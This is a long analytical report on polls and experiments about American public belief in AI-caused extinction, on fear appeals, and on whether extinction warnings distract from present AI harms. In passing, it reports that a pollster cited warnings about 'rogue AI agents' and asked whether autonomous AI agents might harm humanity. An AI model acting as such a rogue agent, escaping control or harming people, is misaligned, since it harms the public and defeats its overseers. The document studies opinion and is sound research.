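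| Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | Future AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

CBS News asked about harm to people, which could include a car crash, so its result does not measure belief in extinction. The other three pollsters asked about humanity as a whole. They sensibly used ordinary words and avoided "existential catastrophe". Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the meaning of that notion "not completely clear" even in discussions of risk management.

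### Likely, concerned, at risk

The same belief can count as a no in one poll and a yes in another. Suppose someone agrees with the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger that AI without proper safeguards has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone. This person would probably tell Yahoo and YouGov that the outcome was unlikely, which would count as a no. They could reasonably tell Politico that the risk was moderate or even significant, and would surely tell Quinnipiac that they were "very concerned". Both of those answers would count as a yes.

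Politico's answer labels add to the difficulty, because "almost certain" describes only how probable an outcome is, while "significant risk" can also reflect how bad it would be. Coleman and colleagues found that the median American put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5 per cent. Many people might call that a moderate risk, but hardly any would call it likely.

Respondents may not distinguish much between being "concerned" about an outcome and thinking it "likely". According to Rethink Priorities, YouGov's polling in spring 2023 found 46 per cent of Americans very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, and 44 per cent who thought it very or somewhat likely. With so small a difference, the choice between those words probably does not explain the 20-point gap between Yahoo's poll and Quinnipiac's. The gap more likely comes from how each poll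 described the outcome. Yahoo and YouGov asked whether AI "will destroy" humanity, while Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" its survival, which is a much easier claim to accept.

The word "concerned" is ambiguous. Rethink Priorities notes that people may use it to mean that an outcome is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. When Rethink asked 2,444 US adults in April 2023 how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, 72 per cent answered a little or not at all.

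"Likely" is also a vague word. In the Yahoo poll, 61 per cent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence", and 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could not control it. At least 24 per cent of the sample must have thought both were likely. The statements do not quite contradict each other, but so many people probably accepted both because "somewhat likely" meant little more to them than "possible".

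In another poll, from June 2026, only 27 per cent of registered voters called human extinction from AI likely, about half of Yahoo's 53 per cent (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Opinion is unlikely to have halved within eight months, so much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions and samples.

A deadline also lowers the figure. When Rethink asked about extinction caused by AI, 9 per cent thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22 per cent within 50 years. YouGov's 44 per cent came from a question with no time limit, so it could include people who were thinking of centuries from now. The two organisations also used different answer scales, so the whole gap between 22 and 44 per cent cannot be attributed to the deadline. The rise from 9 to 22 per cent is better evidence of the deadline's effect, because the same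 people answered both questions on the same scale.

What people do just before answering a question can also affect their answer. In one experiment, Coleman and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 20 per cent, but it was 9.5 per cent among people who had first answered the same question about a city of one million. In another experiment, a 10-to-15-minute lesson on weighing probabilities against stakes lowered the median estimate of the chance of extinction this century from 12 per cent to 5 per cent, although it taught participants nothing new about the dangers.

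### The answers on offer

The answer format can affect poll results as much as the wording of the question. In March 2026 Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults how concerned they were about AI, and 80 per cent were very or somewhat concerned, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026). Within weeks, YouGov (2026) showed 1,099 adult citizens a list of feelings about advances in AI and asked them to tick all that applied, and only 47 per cent ticked "concerned".

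Excitement was also lower in YouGov's poll, at 16 per cent compared with 35 per cent in Quinnipiac's, so YouGov's respondents were not simply calmer. A direct question makes everyone take a position on concern, and "somewhat concerned" is an easy one. People given a list can skip that word or choose a milder one such as "cautious", which 54 per cent chose.

Offering an "unsure" option also changes the percentage who agree. In the same spring, 70 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs (Quinnipiac University trend tables, 2026), and 64 per cent told YouGov the same. But 18 per cent of YouGov's respondents were not sure, while only 5 per cent of Quinnipiac's gave no opinion. Among people with an opinion, YouGov's figure is the higher one, at 78 per cent compared with 74 per cent for Quinnipiac.

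Middle options can draw people away from a drastic policy. In September, Politico found that 48 per cent of Americans thought AI was "good enough" and wanted to pause its development, while 31 per cent wanted to continue. A Quinnipiac poll the same month offered four options. Only 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47 per cent chose to slow down.

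The largest discrepancy of this kind dates from 2023. Rethink Priorities reports that early that year, Monmouth University found only 9 per cent of Americans expected more good than harm from AI, while 46 per cent expected equal amounts. About three months later, Rethink's own poll offered more gradations of good and harm, and found 48 per cent expecting more good and 19 per cent expecting equal amounts. Monmouth had also described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which Rethink suspects made people think of hostile machines. The description, scale, sample and date all differed, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

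### The warnings of September 2026

Events might also explain some of the differences. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that around the time of the open letter from AI company employees, another Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". The researcher claimed that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging America's leading AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed it.

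*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press report, confirmed the industry's change of tone, reporting that leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Politico's pollsters began work on 13 September, within days of the resignation and Amodei's essay, and the CBS News and Quinnipiac results came out later that month.

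Americans therefore answered these questions while unusually authoritative people were telling them to be afraid. The warnings probably affected their answers, but measuring the effect would require asking the same question shortly before and shortly after the warnings, and none of the three September results on harm or extinction has such a baseline. Quinnipiac also introduced its poll with "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", so people may have been reacting to news about what AI systems had done as much as to predictions of what they might do.

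Answers to questions that pollsters have repeated changed less. In March 2026, 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, after the warnings, the figure was 53 per cent. The share of Americans who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in summer 2023, according to Pew Research Center (2026). It has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since then, including in the most recent poll in June 2026.

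Neither series is about extinction. People could become more afraid for humanity without changing their minds about AI in their daily lives, since a chatbot that helps with homework is still useful even if a later model might be dangerous. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares 2023 with 2026 and finds more concern among liberals but not among conservatives. The September warnings may have raised fear of extinction, but a comparison across three years cannot isolate the effect of one month.

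### One threat at a time, or several

All these figures come from questions about AI alone. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities also asked its respondents to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42 per cent, followed by climate change. Only 4 per cent picked AI, which also ranked below asteroids and pandemics. Yet 22 per cent of the same sample thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years.

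The two results are compatible. Someone who gave AI a 20 per cent chance of ending humanity and nuclear war a 25 per cent chance would be deeply worried about AI but would still pick nuclear war. A forced choice records only the top threat, so it can hide a great deal of fear about the others. The 4 per cent figure also dates from when ChatGPT was less than six months old, so it would be a mistake to quote it as current opinion. Repeating the question now would show whether AI ranks above the older threats or alongside them.

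Coleman and colleagues found a similar contrast for extinction in general. In one American sample, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". Another American sample ranked eight issues, and extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. The samples were small, at 185 and 251 people, and almost two years apart. But the question format is a more plausible explanation than a sudden drop in concern, because people could agree with the first statement without giving up any other priority.

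Rating several goals separately does not solve the problem. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and the same share want it to prioritise protecting workers. Respondents could give both goals the highest rating, so the poll cannot show which they would choose if a law advanced one but set back the other.

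Asking people to choose between dangers can also show what they mean by a threat from AI. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52 per cent said people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent said autonomous AI agents doing so. Many of the 73 per cent who were concerned about human survival may therefore have been picturing a terrorist or a hostile government using AI, rather than the loss of control that some specialists warn about.

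### How to read a poll about extinction

A few checks make these numbers easier to interpret.

1. **Read the whole question, including any conditions.** In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, reported that half of Americans thought advanced AI very likely to cause significant harm to humanity if developed without proper safeguards. A person who fully expected proper safeguards could agree with that. Significant harm is also much less than extinction.

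2. **Find out what else people could have chosen.** A question about one danger can show how many people fear it, but not whether they fear it more than war or unemployment. A question that allows only one choice can show which danger comes first, but not how much people fear the others.

3. **Take the total apart.** Politico's 63 per cent falls to 37 per cent without the people who chose "moderate risk", and Quinnipiac's 73 per cent falls to 38 per cent without those who were "somewhat concerned". The headline on Landymore's article announced that most Americans were "terrified". When YouGov put "scared" on its list in the spring, 23 per cent ticked it.

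4. **Look for earlier answers to the same question, and allow for chance.** The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results from two surveys of about 1,300 Americans each, four months apart and mostly with the same people. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42 to 39 per cent, but the margin of error on that change was about five points either way, so opinion may not have moved at all. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49 to 61 per cent, which is too much to put down to chance.

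## Whether extinction warnings cause alarm, and whether they crowd out other worries

In the experiments so far, warnings about extinction do cause alarm, meaning that people given a warning perceive more risk or worry more than people not given one. The difference tends to be small, at about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in the largest experiments. Polls can show how many people fear extinction, but not whether a warning made them afraid. There is little sign that the warnings make people less concerned about the harm AI is already doing. Researchers know much less about whether the warnings distract newspapers, funders and governments.

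### How a frightening message is supposed to work

Health campaigns have used fear for decades to persuade people to stop smoking or get vaccinated, and psychologists have tried to explain when this works. Their best-known theory is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992. As *How Can E-Cigarette Fear Appeals Improve the Perceived Threat* describes it, people assess the threat before they assess what they can do about it. The process runs as follows:

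1. The listener judges how severe the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems small or remote, they ignore the message and the process stops.
2. If the threat seems serious, the listener considers efficacy: whether the recommended action would work, and whether they could carry it out.
3. If both answers are yes, the listener acts to reduce the danger, which Witte called danger control. If not, they try to reduce the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or resisting the message. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a study of alcohol warnings, describes this second route, fear control, as a form of reactance.

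A smoker who hears about lung cancer can quit, but people who hear that AI might kill everyone often aren't told of anything they can do about it. Because the threat is also extremely severe, the model predicts that many of them will respond to a bare warning about extinction with avoidance or denial. The evidence supports only part of the model.

### Fifty years of fear appeals

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. The experiments date from 1962 to 2014, according to the University of Illinois's *There is something to fear* (2015). In each, one group received a frightening message and another received a milder one or none. The researchers then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

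On average, the frightening message moved people 0.29 standard deviations towards what it recommended, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.35. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. If we picked at random one person who saw the frightening message and one who didn't, the first would be more persuaded about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 if the message had no effect.

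The frightening messages persuaded people only a little, but they raised fear much more. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, it rose by one standard deviation.

Frightening messages worked better when they included an efficacy statement, which assures the audience that the advice works or that they can follow it. This agrees with Witte's model. But Tannenbaum and colleagues did not find that frightening messages backfired without such a statement, although the stronger version of the theory predicts that they would. They found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably did harm.

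Results varied widely between the studies behind these averages. Wong and Cappella found that a frightening message without an efficacy statement left people's intentions unchanged (−0.01), while one with a statement improved them by 0.81 standard deviations. Each comparison involved nearly 280 people. Wurtele and Maddux, with only 40 people per comparison, found an effect of 1.42 with no efficacy statement and −0.11 with a statement about people's ability to follow the advice. Chance explains only about 15 per cent of the variation across all the samples, so the average of 0.29 poorly predicts the effect of any particular message.

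Making a message more frightening did not clearly help either. Across the 21 samples that allowed a comparison between high and moderate fear, the difference was −0.05, with a margin of error from −0.34 to 0.24. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that fear may stop adding to persuasion beyond a certain level. If that also holds for global disasters, a speaker who has already described billions of deaths might gain little by also warning of extinction. But the margin of error is too wide to be confident of this.

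The meta-analysis has other limits as a guide to existential risk. Most of its messages were about personal dangers that individuals could take precautions against, such as cancer, HIV or road accidents. Participants were about 23 years old on average. Fear appeals worked better when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommended a lasting change of habits. Applying political pressure over AI or nuclear weapons looks more like a lasting habit.

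Most experiments also don't measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found stronger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long dispute over whether fear appeals generally work, in which opponents argue that such messages provoke defensive reactions and succeed only in rare cases. An earlier meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok found negative effects under some conditions. The larger analysis is better evidence about the average effect, but campaigners need experiments on AI warnings to learn how people respond to them.

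### Fear and hope in articles about AI

One such experiment compared a frightening article about AI with a hopeful one. Johanna randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, reported in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*. One group read nothing, and each of the others read an article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising work to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

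The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed one. Participants rated existential risk from AI from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). Of those who read the fear article, 9 per cent chose 7, compared with 2 per cent of the control group, who read nothing. The share choosing 1 was a third of that in the control group. The fear article therefore greatly alarmed some readers, but more than nine in ten still chose a rating below 7.

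All three articles also increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.23 standard deviations or more, so hope may have had a slight advantage that was too small to detect. An automatic summary on the forum where Johanna published overstated the result by concluding that hope "creates greater support for AI regulation".

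The fear article had the strongest effect on support for a six-month pause in some AI development, and participants who felt more hopeful were less likely to support the pause. This makes sense, because a pause is an emergency measure and people who think the danger is under control have less reason to want one. Campaigners may therefore need to decide what they are asking for before they choose a tone.

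Johanna also found that frightened readers supported regulation more, but the belief that regulation would work seemed to matter even more. This fits Witte's account of efficacy. However, Johanna randomised which article people read, not their feelings or beliefs, so people who already favoured regulation may have been readier to say that it would work. Readers also found the fear article less credible, which partly offset its effect on perceived risk.

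The study used only one article for each tone, and a commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on these dangers, pointed out that some other feature of the articles might explain the differences. Johanna warns that the analysis tested too many things without firm hypotheses and advises caution in interpreting the results. The safest finding is that a frightening article raises perceived risk, since this effect appeared on all the measures of existential risk.

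### Ordinary dangers and a single sentence

A larger experiment shows that an article about the risks of AI can change opinions without dwelling on extinction. In May 2024 Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen gave Americans an invented news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. Both articles covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. A control group read only a definition. They published the results in *Science Communication* in 2025.

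The risk article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on these areas and on quality of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, while the benefits article raised them by 0.40. Readers of the risk article also thought it more important for the federal government to regulate AI, by 0.21 points, but readers of the benefits article did not think it less important. Similarly, readers of alarming articles in Hou and colleagues' experiment came to think worse of AI in general.

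Some of the difference between the groups may have existed from the start. Palm and colleagues removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the page with the article, but the control group had no article to read. This rule is probably part of the reason the control group had 1,330 people and the other two had only 829 and 877. The remaining readers may have been more patient or more interested in AI than the controls.

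A single sentence has much less effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* describes an earlier American experiment in which some participants read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". Palm and colleagues report that 55 per cent of them supported developing AI, compared with 58 per cent of those who read no such sentence and 59 per cent of those who read a positive one. The warning also mentioned disrupted lives, so even this small difference may not be due to the mention of extinction.

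### A book event at Harvard

Longer exposure might have a larger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after an event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, which about 180 people attended. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then discussed the book for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised counterarguments.

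Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of the 89 respondents gave the same answer both times.

The median moved so far because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent and 60–80 per cent. The median is the middle person's answer, so it could jump by 20 points when only a few people moved up one range. The mean better summarises how much the event changed the audience's views.

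People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine gave a higher probability afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who considered themselves experts, two gave a lower probability and none gave a higher one. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to engage with the counterarguments, but two people are too few to show a trend.

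The audience was far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with that title are probably interested in the subject, and perhaps find the argument plausible. The event also had no control group. Some people may have reported a higher probability because they had just spent an hour with the person arguing for it, although the survey was anonymous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if sceptics were more likely to leave early or ignore the second one, the results would exaggerate the change.

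Still, 29 people moved up and only six moved down, a split too lopsided to be random changes of mind. The event almost certainly had some effect on what people reported that evening. Nobody asked them again a month later, so it's unclear whether the effect lasted. The Existential Risk Observatory's own study of AI warnings, which *Paper summary* describes, has the same weakness: it also compared people's answers before and after a message without a control group.

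### Nuclear winter and retaliation

Someone who comes to fear a danger more does not necessarily change their mind about policy. *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) measured a policy choice directly, in a survey experiment on nuclear war with 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States. Half of them spent a minute looking at two graphics about nuclear winter, the global famine that could follow a nuclear war if smoke blocked the sun.

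Everyone then read a fictional news story in which Russia exploded three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, and said whether they would support various responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia. The graphics reduced support for a strike a little:

| Country | Support without the graphics | Support after the graphics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) | 3.6 points |
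| Britain | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) | 2.9 points |

Ingram describes these as reductions of 16 and 13 per cent, but the counts give 17 and 14 per cent. Both pairs are relative to the starting level, and readers could easily mistake them for falls in percentage points. The report's key findings also swap the two countries' counts. The national totals show that the table has them the right way round.

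Ingram calls the results statistically significant, but a simple test of the counts does not support this for either country alone. If the graphics had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 8 per cent of the time in the American sample and 15 per cent in the British one. With the countries combined, the figure falls to about 2 per cent. The graphics therefore probably reduced support, by around 3 points, but the real effect could be from almost nothing to 6 points.

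Support for a strike reportedly fell by a third or more among people who voted for the governing parties, from 24.6 to 15.8 per cent among Democrats and from 33.3 to 22.3 per cent among British Conservatives. The whole American reduction came from Democrats. Among everyone else in the American sample, 62 people supported a strike without seeing the graphics and 65 supported one after seeing them. There is no obvious reason why nuclear winter would matter only to supporters of the president's party, so this may partly be a chance result of dividing up the sample.

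The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of nuclear winter. People who saw the graphics also answered questions about how most victims of a nuclear war would die, and the graphics covered deaths from the explosions as well as from famine. Any reminder of mass death might have had a similar effect. But everyone, including the control group, read a warning that a strike on Russia risked a broader nuclear war, which may have made the effect of the graphics look smaller.

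Other research suggests that the number of deaths may not be the most persuasive part of such a message. Political Violence at a Glance's *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don't Understand the Consequences?* describes an experiment in which reading about the suffering of people hit by nuclear weapons made Americans significantly less likely to support using the weapons, even without a threat to humanity as a whole.

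Most of the AI experiments gave participants a warning with no rebuttal, but in real life people would also hear from the other side. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* describes Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino's finding that Americans' views on nuclear use can shift depending on the arguments they see in press reports and how conflicting information is presented. The effects in the AI experiments may therefore be larger than a campaign could expect once its opponents reply.

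### The claim that extinction is a distraction

Some people who study AI's present harms do not want extinction warnings to succeed. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, complained that a "ghost story" was drawing attention away from the problem regulation needed to solve. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against bias in AI, said that prioritising hypothetical dangers "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

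The harms they have in mind include biased decisions about jobs and loans, false information, surveillance and poor working conditions. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that rich groups in the global North promote fears of extinction while poorer countries suffer the immediate damage from AI.

This claim draws on what psychologists call a finite pool of worry. People can worry about only so much at once, so more fear of one danger leaves less for another. Blake Richards and three other AI researchers similarly argued in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from each other about where to direct it. A popular new worry could therefore draw a society's attention away from older ones.

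*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into three claims that must all be true: that a supposed effect happened, that talk of existential risk caused it, and that it took attention away from present harms. One supposed effect is that such talk encourages hype and investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, and that the rapid development of AI then caused the fears. Even if the fears did attract investors, this would not necessarily reduce attention to bias.

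The same analysis gives more weight to the worry that technology executives might use existential risk to argue that they should regulate themselves. That could well distract from present harms. But rules for present harms might also reduce the risk of a catastrophe, so people who worry about either would have a reason to support them.

Fear of AI might also spread from one danger to another, rather than draw on a finite pool of worry. In Palm and colleagues' experiment, people who read about AI's risks came to trust science a little less and to agree more strongly that scientists should understand future problems before releasing AI applications. If worry about extinction spreads in this way, it could increase concern about bias and job losses.

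### Testing the distraction claim

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested the claim, with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

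Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style. The experiment tested the effect of emphasising different topics and did not compare different names for the risks.

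Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who read the existential headlines differed from the control group's. A negative number for immediate harms would suggest that the headlines distracted people from those harms. An asterisk marks differences that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

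| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | +0.28* (5-point scale) | not reported | +0.25* (5-point), +0.31 (10-point) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | +0.18* (5-point) | not reported | +0.12 (5-point), +0.14 (10-point) |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | not asked | +0.36 (10-point) | +0.07 (10-point) |
| Impact of immediate harms | not asked | −0.42 (10-point) | +0.11 (10-point) |

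The existential headlines did cause alarm: readers rated AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. Six of the seven results for immediate harms are also positive, and the only statistically significant one is an increase. If anything, most of the evidence suggests that worry about extinction spreads to present harms.

The exception is the second experiment, in which people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction (p = 0.051). A sceptic could reasonably see it as a sign of distraction, since present harms may look minor beside the end of humanity. But when the larger third experiment repeated the question, the rating rose slightly. The published figures from that experiment imply a true effect between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a large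 fall is unlikely, at least among Americans.

People who read nothing about extinction thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than an existential catastrophe, and so did people who read the warnings. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reported that people worry more about present problems than about a future catastrophe. But participants thought the two would have about equal impact if they occurred. It seems odd to rate the impact of bias or false information as highly as that of an existential catastrophe. Perhaps people gave high ratings to everything that sounded serious, and a ten-point scale left little room to distinguish a disaster from the end of humanity.

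These ratings are also an imperfect test of the finite pool of worry. A person can think that both extinction and job losses have become more likely without choosing between them, because estimating a probability doesn't take up time and attention the way worrying does. Researchers could test the idea more strictly by asking people to divide a budget between the two problems, or by recording which one they still talked about a week later. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants in the earlier experiments to rank risks, but their main conclusion rests on the separate ratings.

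### Attention in newspapers, foundations and governments

Each participant saw one set of headlines on one occasion. People who hear about extinction every day for a year might respond differently, either because they get used to it or because it gradually displaces other subjects. The experiments also did not test whether extinction stories reduce concern about present harms by taking their place in the news. For example, an article about extinction may replace one about a biased hiring program on a front page, leaving readers unaware of the program.

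Extinction warnings could therefore distract newsrooms or ministries even if they do not distract individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open whether the warnings affect political agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

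Some agendas have room for only a few subjects. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. Whether the summit's emphasis counts as a distraction depends on whether those other bodies dealt with them.

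Extinction warnings do not seem to have crowded out funding for work on AI's present harms, at least in 2023. That August, three months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. In November, ten American philanthropies announced plans to spend more than $200 million on addressing AI's present harms.

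The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of AI hype, welcomed Hoes and Gilardi's study and admitted he had been wrong to think that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, partly because campaigners on the two issues seemed to have helped each other, even though they generally avoided working together. The grants are consistent with that view, but foundations can take months to decide, and nobody knows how much they would have given if the extinction warnings had never made the news.

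## Why many people accept the danger and do nothing

Voters who think AI will probably wipe out humanity seem hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a top political issue. Some campaigners blame deep psychological habits, such as refusing to think about death. The evidence for most of these explanations is weak, and people also fail to act on worries about climate change and about AI taking jobs. Somewhat better evidence supports the simpler explanation that people have more pressing concerns and doubt that anything they did would help.

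"Apathy" here means accepting that a danger is real but neither treating it as a priority nor acting on it. Someone who dismisses the danger as science fiction is a disbeliever instead. The definition covers what people say and do, but not why. One person may know that billions could die but feel little about it. Another may be frightened but have concluded, perhaps correctly, that they can do nothing useful. Most people wouldn't call the frightened person apathetic, but a pollster who asked only about beliefs and priorities would get the same answers from both.

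### Belief and priority in one poll

The online magazine The Argument asked about both in a poll of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. As Jain reports, 27 per cent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, 6 per cent put AI among their two top issues, and 25 per cent did the first without the second. Subtraction gives the rest:

| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
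|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI likely | 2% | 25% | 27% |
| Everyone else | 4% | 69% | 73% |
| Total | 6% | 94% | 100% |

About 7 per cent of believers ranked AI highly, compared with about 5 per cent of other voters.

Even this small difference may come from rounding. The published 27 per cent could be anything from 26.5 to 27.5, and the 25 per cent anything from 24.5 to 25.5, so the share of voters who were believers and also ranked AI highly could be as low as 1 per cent or as high as 3. At the low end, 4 per cent of believers ranked AI highly, fewer than the 7 per cent of other voters who did. At the high end, 11 per cent of believers and 4 per cent of other voters did.

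If expecting extinction had nothing to do with ranking AI among one's top two priorities, 6 per cent of believers would still rank it there by coincidence. They would make up 1.6 per cent of all voters, leaving 25.4 per cent who believed but didn't rank AI that highly, which rounds to the published 25. The poll is therefore compatible with no connection between belief and priority. It does rule out a strong connection, because even at the high end about nine in ten believers left AI out of their top two.

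The poll's headline said that these voters "don't care", which is an overstatement because the group would include anyone whose third-biggest concern was AI. More people name AI when they can choose more issues. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 35 per cent of 1,119 adults told AP-NORC in October 2026 that AI was among the most important issues for their vote. The AI industry's warnings in September may explain some of that increase, but far more adults named the economy (85 per cent) and the cost of living (84 per cent).

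Few voters name AI when they have to think of an issue themselves. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters in June to name, in a few words, the most important political issue. The economy came first with 34 per cent and climate change got 1 per cent, while AI had no category of its own. In polling described in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen faster than any other issue's. When Americans voted in November, about four in ten said the economy was the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten said the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026).

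Voters can rationally put grocery prices above the risk of extinction from AI if they think that the next Congress can do something about prices but not about AI, or that the candidates on their ballot hardly differ on AI.

### The same gap over climate change and jobs

Climate researchers have compared easy responses with ones that take effort. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries, including a control group that read a passage of literature instead. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for policies such as carbon taxes, and willingness to share a climate fact on social media. Participants could then do up to eight pages of a dull task, searching for certain combinations of digits. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

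A gloomy message about the consequences of climate change raised willingness to share by 12.1 per cent, the most of the 11 interventions. The effects on opinion were smaller. Belief rose by at most 2.3 points on a 100-point scale, and policy support by at most 2.6. None of the 11 led people to plant more trees than the control group did, and several, including the gloomy message, led them to plant fewer.

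Climate sceptics also became more willing to share a fact about how much eating less meat and dairy could cut emissions after they saw the gloomy message. But the message reduced support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change ranged from very low to moderate. Both results can be true because sharing the fact doesn't commit anyone to supporting a carbon tax. The researchers estimated most participants' prior beliefs instead of asking about them, so the line between sceptics and others is approximate.

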